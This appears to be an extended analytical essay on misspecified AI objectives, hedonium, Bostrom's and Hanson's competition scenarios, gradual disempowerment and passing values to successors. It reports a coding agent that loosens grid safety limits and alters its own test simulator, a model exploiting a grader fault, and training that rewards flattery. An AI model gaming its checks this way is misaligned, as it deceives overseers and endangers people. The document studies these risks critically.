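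A NeurIPS reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) objected that much of its argument depends on the assumption of strictly increasing values and costs. In the model, taking resources from one attribute always makes room for more of another, but in reality this is often false. A government that cared only about output might still pay for medicine, because sick workers produce little. But it would lose that reason once machines could replace the workers.

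The theorem also covers only goals that leave something out. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports a criticism by Neth (2026) that a goal could respond to every attribute and still be too simple, and proves that such a goal can be just as dangerous. If no attribute of a state could increase without another decreasing, then some goal that always rewards more of every attribute ranks that state highest, however bad it is for us. The paper's example is a restaurant run by an AI whose goal rewards both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but which could still give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

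The town's planner could make the same mistake. Suppose he counts both goods but adds them up, valuing a unit of medicine at 99 per cent of a unit of housing. He will still move every unit from medicine to housing, because each move raises his total by 0.01. His weights are almost perfect, but he is wrong about how the goods combine. Under the product rule, having no medicine reduces the total value to zero. The rulers in the previous section gave company too much weight but did little harm, because they knew that value was a product and so kept some of each good.

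Cross and colleagues also consider a goal that matches ours almost everywhere. Two trains approach a junction whose two switches have four possible settings, one of which causes a crash. An AI could value the other three exactly as we do but rank the crash above them all. Twenty switches would have more than a million settings, and disagreement about a single one would still be enough to cause a crash. But these results show only that such goals exist. Cross and colleagues concede that some of the goals they construct are not very natural, and they do not estimate how likely training is to produce such a goal.

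Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that catastrophe is the usual result when a sufficiently capable agent pursues a fixed goal that scores only outcomes. They compare two robots. One acts at random and falls over, which is useless but harmless. The other is superintelligent and pursues a goal chosen at random, and its competence makes it dangerous because it can rearrange the world into something that nobody wants. In another example, a utility company rewards a coding agent for reducing power cuts. Most of these are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator that tests its code, and the grid is left at risk of a catastrophic blackout.

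Under their assumptions, the information needed to specify a safe goal grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is a capable agent's best chance of bringing about any one outcome. An agent is very unlikely to be able to achieve a detailed outcome, such as the whole future history of a power grid, exactly as specified. The designer would therefore need to describe millions or billions of acceptable alternatives.

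This part of the argument is less secure. The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another, but anyone who knows that a blackout in March is bad can guess that one in April would be bad too. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same value, but learning the value of one group still gives no information about the others. Human moral ideas generalise much further, so someone who understands why cruelty to dogs is wrong has also learned something about how to treat horses.

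### Hedonium

A hedonist would deny that pleasure is a crude objective. Hedonium is matter arranged solely to produce as much pleasure as possible. If pleasant and unpleasant experiences are the only things that make a life go well or badly, then turning the universe into hedonium would lose nothing worth keeping.

The philosopher David Pearce makes much of the case for this view in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), which treats value as a kind of experience that biology can intensify. He thinks people pursue many things in the hope of lasting happiness and are nearly always disappointed, because the brain soon returns to its usual mood, even after a lottery win or a wedding. On this view, achievement and romance are indirect and unreliable means of producing a feeling, and a civilisation that could produce the feeling directly would give up only the indirect means. Pearce describes rats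 with electrodes in their pleasure centres that stimulate themselves for days rather than eat or mate, and apparently never get bored. He considers the human equivalent a legitimate choice.

Pearce does not recommend it, however. He hopes for varied and active lives on what he calls gradients of bliss, in which people feel better at some times than at others but never suffer. He notes that raising the level of dopamine, a chemical involved in motivation, tends to make people more active and interested in more things. Hedonism therefore does not have to lead to hedonium. But a machine that maximised pleasure without limit would produce Pearce's lives only if they yielded more pleasure from the same matter than one perfect moment on a loop, which would be a lucky coincidence.

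Pluralists, who think that several things are good in themselves, often appeal to intuition. Muehlhauser and Helm infer from our dislike of worlds designed to maximise pleasure that pleasure is not the only thing we value. This dislike is better evidence about what we value than about what is good. A hedonist can reply that people who read about such worlds don't feel the pleasure in them, and that evolution made us want mates and status whether or not they would make us happy.

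That explanation applies equally to the hedonist, since evolution also made us like pleasure. He might answer that he knows pleasure is good because he feels it, whereas he only believes that knowledge is good. This is a reasonable argument that pleasure is good. But the hedonist also holds that nothing else is good, and he could not learn that from any amount of pleasure.

Pluralists still have to say how much the other goods matter. Suppose that pleasure provides a tenth of the value of flourishing lives, and that hedonium would produce 1,000 times as much pleasure from the same resources. If the values of different goods simply add up, the hedonium is worth 100 times as much as the lives it replaced. Even if the value of pleasure grows only with the square root of its amount, the hedonium is worth about three times as much. So pluralists who think hedonium would be nearly worthless have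 to claim either that pleasure can add only a limited amount of value, or that it counts for little in a mind that knows and loves nothing. Both claims are plausible, but neither follows from the fact that other things matter. The figures here are invented, and nobody knows how efficient hedonium would be. If it produced less than ten times as much pleasure, the flourishing lives would be worth more even under simple addition.

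Hedonists have their own reason to fear a machine that maximises pleasure. If its designers defined pleasure as a reward signal, the machine might fill the universe with circuits that counted upwards and felt nothing, which a hedonist should regard as no better than paperclips. To avoid this, hedonists would need to know which physical systems have feelings, and on Ord's figures they could wait a very long time for the answer without losing much.

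### From a single maximiser to a whole society

Real societies have more than one planner and more than one goal. Suppose that the town had a second planner who cared only about medicine and controlled its 10 units and half of the idle ones. Each planner would end up with 50 units. This is the best possible result under both the square-root and the product rule, although neither planner wanted a balance. Something like this may explain why crude measures have done limited damage so far. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell blame systems that maximise engagement for contributing to misinformation and addiction online. Those harms are serious, but the companies responsible still have to deal with courts, parents and advertisers.

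But having many goals protects only what some powerful group cares about. If the town also had farm animals whose welfare mattered, two planners who ignored them would strip their pasture as thoroughly as one planner would. Rival groups may also end up serving a goal none of them chose, if the ones that grow fastest replace the rest.

A society can also change its goals when they go wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regularly updating a robot's goal can keep it useful if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly relative to how fast people react, and lets people alter its goal. In the town, people could tell the planner to count whichever good was scarcer at the time, and he would move towards an even split. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also suggest making the robot leave unchanged any attributes its goal doesn't mention. Under that rule, the planner would have to stop when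 the idle units ran out.

The NeurIPS referees found difficulties with both remedies. A robot that had to keep everything constant might prune a growing tree for ever so that its height never changed. To choose the right attributes to count, people would have to know what they valued most, but the problem arose because they could not specify that. Marklund and colleagues agree that designers can usually correct a particular failure once they have found it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Revision is therefore a good defence against damage that appears early and that people can undo. It would probably fail if a government had already replaced its voters with contented machines, because the machines would be unlikely to complain.

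Another approach is to cap the goal. A machine whose goal is to have a million paperclips, and no more, has little use for the resources of a second galaxy. But if it must be as certain as possible that it has a million, it might keep recounting them and building defences around them. The cap works better if the machine only has to be reasonably sure.

A cap also needs to apply to each result, not just to the average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) examines a common safeguard for language models, a penalty for straying far from their original behaviour. A model might, for example, receive marks out of 10 for its essays, except that one very strange essay exploits a fault in the marking and receives a billion. If the model produces the strange essay once in a million times and ordinary essays otherwise, its average mark is about 1,000. The penalty is tiny because the model's behaviour has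 barely changed, and its ordinary essays are no better than before. If each essay's mark were capped at 10, a rare error could add almost nothing to the average, but a cap on the average alone would not remove the problem, because the model could reach that cap in the same way.

Finally, an agent could pursue its goal less intensely. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues for a principled limit on how strongly general-purpose AI optimises, and Cross and colleagues recommend work on quantilisers, an idea from Jessica Taylor. A quantiliser set at 1 per cent picks at random from the best-scoring 1 per cent of the actions it might ordinarily have taken. This makes any action at most 100 times more likely than it would ordinarily be. A disastrous action that ordinarily had a one in a billion chance would now have at most a one in ten million chance, whereas a maximiser would choose it every time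 if it scored highest.

This protection depends on the agent's ordinary behaviour being fairly safe, and it weakens as the agent makes more decisions. Over ten million independent decisions, the risk of at least one disaster could reach 63 per cent. A quantiliser is also unlikely to find a cure for cancer if that requires steps that are very rare in its ordinary behaviour.

Marklund and colleagues prove what they call Goldilocks' law. Under mild conditions, even a goal that contains very little information about what people want can make things better than no guidance would, if the agent pursues it with the right intensity. The theorem shows that a suitable intensity exists but not what it is. The town's planner should stop when housing reaches 90 units, but he cannot learn this from his housing figures, so someone has to monitor the hospital too. A neighbouring town that never stops building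 may also grow rich enough to buy up the land of the town that stopped.

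## Whether enjoyment and consciousness would survive competition

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) asks whether competition like that between the two towns could gradually remove everything that makes life worth living. This could happen without anyone pursuing a crude objective if agents that enjoy themselves grow more slowly than those that do not.

He argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who thinks that all is for the best. On this view, evolution's record shows that we can trust it, whether biological or cultural, to keep improving things. It began with unconscious replicators and led to creatures that think and feel, and in the past few centuries culture and technology have given billions of people longer and richer lives.

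Bostrom objects that the record may be due to luck. Suppose that on 99.9 per cent of the planets where life appears, it dies out before anyone can wonder where it came from. Everyone who does wonder will live on one of the other planets, and will look back on an unbroken series of successes. They would see the same thing if success were practically guaranteed, so we cannot tell which is true from our own past successes, although we might be able to from the details of evolutionary history. He also objects that a trend can end. Even if the rise of intelligent life was nearly inevitable, the conditions that favoured minds like ours may not last. He claims only that we have no good reason to be confident about whether they will change for the worse.

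### An empty economy and an endless working day

Bostrom describes two futures in which evolution continues to produce more complex and capable things, but the result is worth little or nothing. The first begins with uploads, people whose brains have been scanned and run as software. An upload with a business might stop doing her own arithmetic and rent a module that does it better. Later she might rent one for language, and then one that examines her goals and makes her personal decisions. Uploads who preferred to do these things themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, would be less efficient, and their rivals would gradually outcompete them.

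Eventually the economy might consist entirely of such modules and the networks that connect them. We do not usually think that a company has feelings beyond those of its staff, or that a surgeon wrongs a piece of brain tissue by removing it. Bostrom says that if neither the networks nor the modules were conscious, the society would in a sense be uninhabited, however rich and clever it was. He does not object to machines replacing biological humans, but he worries that these machines would have no welfare of their own.

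This future depends on separate modules being more efficient than whole minds. A mathematics module might work well only with a language module made to fit it, in which case something like a human mind could remain the best design. Firms face a similar choice between employing people and buying in services, and networks of freelancers have not replaced them all. Bostrom accepts that whole minds might be more efficient, but points out that our minds evolved under the limits of biological brains, which cannot copy their parts or exchange them with other brains.

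In the second future, consciousness survives without enjoyment. People value humour, love, dancing, friendship and sport for their own sake, and liking such things helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. But perhaps the most successful workers of the future will do nothing but dull, intense and repetitive work to make tiny improvements in some measure of output.

A replicator can quickly lose what it no longer needs. In 1967, the biologist Sol Spiegelman put a strand of viral RNA in a dish with the raw materials for making copies, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a new dish. The RNA no longer needed to produce protein coats, so the strands that copied themselves fastest took over. According to *Technology will destroy human nature*, a strand of 4,500 units had shrunk to 220 after 74 generations. The essay warns that people will likewise lose whatever technology makes unnecessary,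 including separate identities and eventually conscious thought. But the RNA only had to reproduce, whereas an economy rewards many abilities. One commenter on the essay noted that human development has so far gone in the opposite direction.

### Why present comforts may be temporary

Bostrom describes human nature as in evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that our inherited motives do not suit present conditions. Someone who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate sperm or eggs at every opportunity, but hardly anyone does, because few people want descendants as such. If technology and society stayed as they are for long enough, people would probably come to want more children, or to dislike contraception. Culture could bring this about sooner than genes. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that rejects birth control, average nine children per woman in the figures he cites.

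Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. It has done so for two centuries, partly because people choose to have few children and each child takes years to grow up. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and the copies would already be adults. If one upload and its copies doubled in number every week, there would be about 4.5 quadrillion after a year. Even settling space in every direction at the speed of light would not help for long, because the available resources would grow much more slowly than the population. If nothing limited copying, incomes would fall until nobody could afford to copy themselves often, and an upload who spent money on music would have fewer copies than one who did not.

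Even if only a few uploads chose to copy themselves without limit, their copies would soon outnumber everyone else's. Bostrom thinks we can safely assume that some people alive today would do so.

More hopefully, play might survive as a way of showing off. A peacock's tail is a reliable sign of health because only a healthy bird can bear the burden. Jokes, poems and parties may be hard-to-fake signs of intelligence or wealth, and future agents might need such signs too.

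Bostrom has several doubts about this. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, and uploads would not need mates to reproduce. They might also have easier ways of proving their qualities. Banks already rely more on a borrower's financial statements than on visible signs of wealth, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would not need to judge it by displays such as humour. Some displays also use up resources without having any value in themselves. In the potlatch ceremonies of the American Northwest, rival chiefs publicly destroyed large amounts of their own wealth. The point about auditors is perhaps the most worrying, although it assumes that they would know what to look for, and nobody can yet tell from a brain scan who will be a loyal friend.

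### Extinction and a shrinking share

Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they keep both consciousness and activities they enjoy for their own sake. Rivals could outcompete them by taking their resources until no eudaemonic agents were left. Or the eudaemonic agents could survive indefinitely, and even grow richer, while their share of the world's wealth fell towards zero.

Suppose that eudaemonic agents begin with 99 per cent of all wealth and spend part of their income on enjoying themselves, so their wealth grows by 1 per cent a year. Their rivals begin with 1 per cent and reinvest everything, so their wealth grows by 2 per cent a year. The two groups are equally rich when 99 × 1.01ᵗ = 1.02ᵗ, which gives t = ln 99 / ln(1.02/1.01), or about 466 years. By then the eudaemonic agents are about 103 times as rich as at the start. After 1,000 years they are about 21,000 times as rich but own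 only half of 1 per cent of the total.

Bostrom would call this a disaster as well, because the rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives. The eudaemonic agents might disagree, since they would be extremely rich. Whether they were right would depend partly on whether the value of the future rises in proportion to the resources that go into good lives. That depends on one's moral view, as Moorhouse and MacAskill showed. Bostrom also doubts that the rivals would respect the eudaemonic agents' property for ever.

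The outcome depends heavily on the gap in growth rates and on when growth stops. If the rivals grew by 1.01 per cent a year instead of 2, they would need about 46,000 years to catch up. Ord's figures imply that only a limited number of galaxies can ever be reached, and once agents had claimed them all, secure property rights would fix each group's share. In the original example, the eudaemonic agents would hold half of everything if growth stopped after 466 years, but almost nothing if it continued for 1,000.

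### Changing what succeeds

One response is to accept whatever happens, on the grounds that the fitter agents deserve to win. Bostrom answers that if a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but nobody would think this made their victory good. Another response is despair, but evolution doesn't prevent us from changing the conditions under which agents compete.

We could try to prevent rival types from arising. Digital minds could check each copy against the original, which would make accidental mutations extremely rare. But minds also change through learning, enhancement and exchanging modules, and stopping all unwelcome changes might require preventing all experimentation. Even that would fail if some of the original population already had the wrong preferences, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove them.

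He therefore prefers to change what succeeds. Governments could ban outsourcing, but this would be expensive if modules were the best way to do many jobs. It would be cheaper to tax outsourcing and use the money to subsidise minds that enjoy their lives. These eudaemonic agents could even end up with more resources than they would have had alone if their surviving rivals made the whole economy much larger.

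A modest tax could protect the eudaemonic agents within one country, but that country could still fall behind others that spend less on enjoyment. Suppose that the two groups in the example have become equally rich. If the rivals pay half of 1 per cent of their wealth to the eudaemonic agents each year, both groups will grow by 1.5 per cent a year and remain equal. But another country that has no such tax and grows by 2 per cent a year will eventually become richer than both groups combined. Even if it starts with only 1 per cent of the world's wealth, it will do so in about 935 years. The protection might end sooner, because a government that expected to fall behind could abolish the tax in advance.

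Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution in the long run. It might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a machine, a stable alliance, or even a shared moral code with some means of enforcing itself. Whatever its form, a singleton has no outside competitors, so it can adopt policies that slow growth. In an email, the economist Hanson (2003) argued similarly that nobody could take over evolution in the long run without unified control of the universe.

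A singleton would need to keep its settlers loyal across enormous distances. Bostrom suggests that it give each settler a basic desire to obey its fundamental laws and to pass that desire on, and that it wait to settle space until it knows how to do this reliably. He also warns that a singleton might be oppressive and permanent. *Technology will destroy human nature* doubts that any such plan would work but doesn't say where it would fail. In his July 2025 talk "Can goodness compete?", Carlsmith considers whether a civilisation that had limited its own competitiveness would meet aliens that had not, since it would lose to them. He guesses that they would never meet, because life is probably extremely rare.

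### Whether markets would be enough

An economist might ask why enjoyment needs a subsidy when people who value lives rich in friendship and music can spend their own money on them, just as they now choose between saving and spending on holidays. Bostrom gives three reasons why free markets might not protect eudaemonic agents. First, their rivals might rob them, either by force or by persuading governments to pass unfair laws. Second, nobody yet owns the distant resources that both groups would want. Third, the values of eudaemonic agents or their descendants might change over the generations.

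The remaining reason is that the survival of eudaemonic agents may be a public good, something that benefits people whether or not they pay for it. Suppose a million people would each pay up to £100 to make sure such agents exist in the distant future, and that this would cost £50 million. Together they value the project at twice its cost, and an equal share would be £50 each. But £50 is a millionth of the total and will almost certainly make no difference, so each person may keep her money and hope the others pay.

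Eudaemonic agents might survive open conflict by allying with some of their rivals. Advanced minds might be able to prove that their commitments were permanent, in which case the eudaemonic agents on the winning side would be safe. Bostrom regards this as a wasteful and dangerous way to reach a singleton that people could have set up peacefully.

### Settlers selected for speed

Competition could be fiercest over resources that nobody owns yet. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) models a wave of settlers spreading from star to star. He assumes that nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed systems, so whoever arrives first keeps them. In the model, colonies have different aims and make their own decisions, and the process continues long enough for selection to determine how the colonies at the front behave.

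Each colony grows for a while and then sends out ships, most of which are lost on the way. If a colony sends 1,000 ships and one in 500 gets through, it founds two new colonies on average. If it launched earlier, with only 500 ships, it would still found one on average, and would do so sooner. As long as the colonies at the front have ships to spare, some of them can pull ahead by sending fewer ships sooner. In the end, only one ship from each leading colony survives on average, and the leaders care mainly about staying in front, whatever the first settlers wanted.

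Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. He was trying to explain why we see no sign of aliens, and the comparison suggests that a colonised region could look nearly empty. There is also some hope for eudaemonic agents, because the leaders would have little interest in star systems that cannot support rapid growth, and slower settlers with different aims might take them later. Hanson allows for such later waves, and says that neglecting them is perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis.

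The model also requires many generations of selection. *Space races* points out that Hanson's settlers travel short distances, whereas settlement by very long journeys would involve few generations and might go differently. *Relativistic Colonization* reports a claim that one solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every galaxy within reach. If so, the probes would all carry the values of whoever launched them, and there would be hardly any time for faster rivals to evolve between galaxies. The people who launched the probes would then influence the outcome more than competitive pressures at the frontier. In Hanson (2008), the settlers' character also depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during one crucial period.

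### Expanding now and enjoying it later

The researcher Carl Shulman argues that caring about happiness need not slow a civilisation's expansion. He imagines two neighbouring civilisations that start to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with rich and happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can do exactly what the Locusts do until they reach the most distant galaxies available, and only then create happy lives.

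Their probes would have to carry instructions for this later stage, but any probe capable of settling a galaxy would already contain a vast amount of information. Shulman suggests that the instructions might add a billionth to the stored data and slow the probe by perhaps a trillionth. After ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, which is much less than the differences due to chance. This delay would eventually be decisive if space were endless, but the expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can go. The instructions are also unlikely to mutate, because computers can compare copies and correct errors.

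The same strategy would work in the earlier example. If the eudaemonic agents reinvested everything until nothing was left to claim, they would grow by 2 per cent a year and keep their 99 per cent share. They would have to be very patient, though, and the generations that did the work would miss most of the enjoyment. Hanson accepted Shulman's reasoning, provided the settlers had enough foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that it is easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a patient human. Another commenter asked whether the probes might themselves suffer, in which case there would also be a moral objection to the delay.

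Carlsmith calls the idea behind Shulman's reply the strategy-stealing assumption, a term he takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The idea is that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage, because they can copy whatever their rivals do and use what they gain differently. Carlsmith distinguishes failures of this assumption from races that leave every competitor worse off. Two countries in an arms race have a reason to make a deal because both would prefer smaller arsenals, but locusts have no such reason because they value growth and consumption for their own sake.

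He imagines Locusts that burn an entire galaxy to travel 1 per cent faster to the next. Eudaimonians who wanted to keep up would have to burn what they hoped to use. Shulman's figures deal with the burden of carrying good intentions, and they do not help much if waste itself brings a large advantage. But Shulman also replies that burning a galaxy makes sense for the Eudaimonians only while there are more galaxies to win. Half the volume of a sphere lies in the outermost 21 per cent of its radius, so a civilisation spreading outwards would claim much of its territory late, when few galaxies were left to win. The Locusts would probably ruin their own share anyway.

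Good values could be a handicap in other ways. Carlsmith mentions agents that refuse to lie or steal, agents that must protect frail biological humans, and agents that think carefully before acting. This last group may have the most difficulty with Shulman's plan, which lets them postpone enjoyment until the competition is over, because they would still have to work out beforehand whether they should compete. On Ord's figures, a delay loses little only if nobody else sets out first. Carlsmith admits that his argument is a little unfair, because he can imagine whichever rival does best against good values, and that rival may not exist. He still concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least from locust-like agents, despite the dangers of such control.

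### Attack and defence in space

The eudaemonic agents would also need to keep what they had claimed. If a small force could defend a galaxy against a large one, these agents could spend nearly all their other resources on living well. If attackers had the advantage, the eudaemonic agents would have to build weapons for as long as the locusts did.

*Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) includes the argument that defenders have an advantage because an invading fleet has to stop when it arrives. Its home galaxy can help it accelerate, but nobody at the destination will help it slow down, so it must carry its own braking fuel. If braking took nine tonnes of fuel for every tonne that arrived, the invaders would have to accelerate ten tonnes to deliver one. The defenders are already there, so they do not need this fuel. Lasers do not need to brake, but their beams cannot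 change direction after firing and would probably miss a target that moved unpredictably during the millions of years they took to arrive.

*Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* reaches the conclusion in its title, but its author, who is not a physicist, warns that he could easily be wrong about particular points. Carlsmith says that people often tell him they are confident of this conclusion, and their confidence surprises him. A commenter on his talk gave defence about an 80 per cent chance of having the advantage, and inferred that leaving locusts alone would lose only about 20 per cent of the future's expected value.

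That inference seems too quick. Destroying a settlement might be easier than capturing it, because a missile does not have to slow down, and locusts might gain a lot by threatening to do so. Strong defences would also protect whatever the locusts reached first, so the outcome would depend on a short race for territory rather than a long war. Shulman's Eudaimonians might do well in that race, but more hesitant agents would lose. The commenter recognised some of this, and mentioned both the race to launch probes and vacuum decay. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical collapse of space itself that a small group might be able to set off, and no advantage in ordinary warfare would protect anyone from it.

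### What a locust world might contain

Even if the locusts won, their world might not be worthless. They would need to build spaceships and outwit their rivals, so unless some mindless replicator did better, they would be highly intelligent. Carlsmith thinks it is an open question whether such intelligence brings consciousness. If any mind that can represent itself and reflect on its own thoughts is conscious to some degree, competition could not remove consciousness without also removing something useful. That would make Bostrom's uninhabited society less likely, at least if some of its structures still had to think about themselves.

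The future of endless work would still be possible, since a conscious worker may be miserable. Carlsmith is less hopeful about pleasure, and notes that agents who cooperate with their equals because it is useful are often not nice to the weak. A locust world might at least be varied, with many kinds of agent constantly adapting to one another, as in nature. This would answer Yudkowsky's complaint about futures that repeat one thing for ever, but variety is limited comfort to anyone who thinks about how most wild animals live. Carlsmith observes that people already disagree about how good nature is.

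During the questions after the talk, someone suggested that competition can also reward goodness, as when firms compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve people in proportion to what they can pay, so a market would produce music only if somebody who wanted it had money.

### Losing influence without a war

The same problem could arise much sooner without anyone leaving Earth. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments now serve people reasonably well partly because they cannot run without them. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of output, and about 60 per cent of output is paid to workers. Firms have to please people because people have money to spend, which they have largely because firms need their work. If machines did that work at lower cost, people would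 earn less and firms would have less reason to please them, even if every machine did what its owner asked.

Governments also depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to educate people and listen to them. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that revenue from machines could have the same effect everywhere. Culture has depended on people too, so a belief that ruined those who held it would usually die out with them. If machines could pass such a belief on to one another, it might spread without limit.

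Kulveit and colleagues, like Bostrom, distinguish a shrinking share from an absolute loss. In relative disempowerment, people may live very comfortably while machines make more and more of the important decisions. The paper's example is many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence over the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, machines bid up the price of land and energy until people struggle to afford food, although entertainment may remain cheap.

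This makes Bostrom's tax look less reassuring. It would let eudaemonic agents survive on payments from more productive rivals, but whoever collected and distributed the money would gain power over them and need little from them. Kulveit and colleagues make this point about governments that share out the wealth produced by AI. People might prevent machines from impoverishing them but become wholly dependent on the state. Without outside competitors, a singleton would be under no competitive pressure either to neglect its citizens or to look after them.

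The paper is about human influence, which is different from the survival of enjoyment. Carlsmith is sure that human workers will eventually be unable to compete with machines at almost any job, but he does not think this has to end human values. Parents who care about their children can hire a security guard stronger than themselves to protect them, and capable machines could likewise work for people who never work themselves. This would last only as long as people kept the power to direct the machines, which Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose. There could also be conscious machines that enjoy their lives, in which case people might lose control of a future that was still full of enjoyment.

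Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that this story leaves out how people would respond. In the story, each loss of influence makes the next more likely, and hardly anything counteracts this. Real societies argue about new technologies, organise against them, and can change course because of what they expect to happen. Just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will, fear of losing control to machines might cause a political upheaval long before any machine could take control.

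This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, and Kulveit and colleagues may be too quick to assume that economic pressure would defeat resistance. But resistance has often worked because somebody needed the people who resisted. Strikes threaten employers who cannot run their factories without workers, and soldiers can bring down a government by refusing to fire. If machines could replace both workers and soldiers, a protest movement would have much less bargaining power, so it would matter a great deal whether people objected before or after that happened.

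## How human values could be passed on to successors

The people alive now would die and leave the world to others even if no rival displaced them. Yudkowsky wants their successors to inherit both human morals and human metamorals, but they could inherit one without the other.

Particular values are like a recipe, and metamorals are like a sense of how the dish should taste. Suppose someone copying a family's soup recipe writes "tablespoon" of salt instead of "teaspoon". A grandson who inherits only the recipe will keep making bad soup. If he has also learned how the soup should taste, he can correct the recipe and may eventually improve on the original. He also has to want good soup, because a rival cook might notice the extra salt and be glad of it.

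### What each channel carries

Genes pass on dispositions more than opinions. Nobody is born believing in a free press, but nearly everyone is born able to feel pain and soon comes to mind when others feel it. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asks why natural selection did not produce creatures who cared only about spreading their genes. Such creatures would have no interest in sex with contraception, and would stop eating sweets once sweets harmed their chances of reproducing. Grandmothers would look after their grandchildren, then kill themselves once they became a burden to the family. Part of his answer is that a mind able to pursue such a goal by reasoning is hard to build, so we have appetites and affections instead.

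Cells copy DNA with very few mistakes, and natural selection removes many of those that interfere with reproduction, but not those that are bad only by our standards. A mutation that made people slightly crueller and gave them more children would spread. Genes also cannot pass values on to a successor that has no human DNA.

Upbringing passes on many of the values that genes do not. It can pass on metamorals as well as rules, because children watch adults argue, apologise and change their minds. But the reasons for a value often get lost. A man who cannot bear to throw away bread may not know that his grandmother picked up the habit during a hungry winter. People notice such losses when they meet someone who learned differently, read an old book or have a child who keeps asking why. If everyone shares a mistake, it can last for centuries. Upbringing also requires a child who can respond to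 it, and a machine without that capacity could not be raised to be kind.

Copying a person's brain into software, which nobody can yet do, might pass on all of that person's values and traits at once. A woman's copy would have her kindness, the standards by which she judged it, her bad temper and convictions she had never put into words. Computers could check later copies against the first file, but they could not check the original scan in the same way. Her friends would have to talk to the copy and decide whether it was still her, and they might easily miss a small loss of patience. Even a perfect scan would preserve only one person's values, and five centuries of unfamiliar experience could change those.

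Training a machine on human text gives it an enormous sample of what people say they value and how they argue about it. The sample leaves out what people never write down and gives most weight to those who write most. Developers then adjust the machine by showing it good answers or rewarding the answers that people prefer. These adjustments can correct only the faults that somebody notices. If a flattering answer pleases people as much as an honest one, the machine may learn to flatter. Developers also cannot just look inside the machine and read a list of its values, so they rely heavily on watching what it does.

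Written principles are the easiest to inspect, because anyone can see whether the text has changed. The text can also include a procedure for its own amendment. Changes in how readers understand it are harder to detect. The wording of a ban on cruel punishments, for example, can stay the same for 200 years while people change their minds about what is cruel.

AI developers combine written principles with training. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how its models should behave, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using written principles, and developers train it on the rewritten answers. A model then judges which of two further answers fits the principles better, and developers use these judgements as feedback for further training. The method works only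 because the model has already learned from human text roughly what words like "harmful" mean. In its constitution of January 2026, Anthropic also explains its reasons for much of what it asks of Claude. Reasons are closer to metamorals than bare rules are, because a reader who understands why a rule exists can tell when it no longer serves its purpose. Outsiders can read the published principles to learn what the developer intended, but they still have to test whether the model learned them.

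### How copying errors add up

Suppose that each generation passes on 99.9 per cent of its values and that nothing lost ever comes back. After 1,000 generations, or roughly 25,000 to 30,000 years, about 37 per cent of the original values would remain (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Half would be gone after 693 generations. To keep 99 per cent for the whole period, each generation would have to pass on 99.999 per cent.

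Error correction greatly reduces the loss of values. If each generation keeps three copies and follows the majority wherever they disagree, a value disappears only if at least two copies lose it at the same time. The chance of that is 3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³, or about three in a million, so 99.7 per cent of the values would remain after 1,000 generations instead of 37 per cent.

Three countries with separate schools and libraries might protect one another's values similarly. But the calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. If one government rewrote the textbooks in all three countries, the majority would be wrong. The 99.9 per cent figure is also invented. Real values do not come in equal, countable units, and forgetting a lullaby is not as bad as forgetting that other people can be hurt.

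### Drift and improvement

Copying values perfectly would also preserve any mistakes in them. For example, a society that inherited the values of a slave-owning age unchanged would still own slaves.

If a civilisation has 100 moral beliefs, 90 of them right, and copies them all perfectly, it will keep its ten mistakes for ever. If each right belief instead has a 0.1 per cent chance of going wrong in each generation, and each wrong belief has the same chance of coming right, the number of right beliefs will fall towards 50, reaching about 55 after 1,000 generations. If people look for their mistakes, and this raises each wrong belief's chance of coming right to 2 per cent, the number will instead rise to about 95.

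New errors are equally likely in both of these changing civilisations, but one improves because its members can recognise errors and want to correct them. They have kept the criterion of improvement that Yudkowsky thinks successors must inherit; without it, he expects only "moral noise". A father who stops hitting his children because he sees that it frightens them and teaches them nothing is applying a standard he already had. If he stops because he no longer cares how they turn out, his behaviour changes in the same way, but he has lost that standard.

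This suggests a test for telling improvement from drift, which is to ask whether people who held the old value would accept the change if they knew the relevant facts and had heard the arguments. Many slave owners would have resisted, but abolitionists could at least appeal to beliefs about fairness and suffering that the owners applied to their own families. The test becomes less reliable over long periods because the standards can change too. Each generation might approve of the next one's small revision, even if the first generation would be appalled by the values of the thousandth. It would then be hard to say whether the first generation had been narrow-minded or the later ones had gone wrong.

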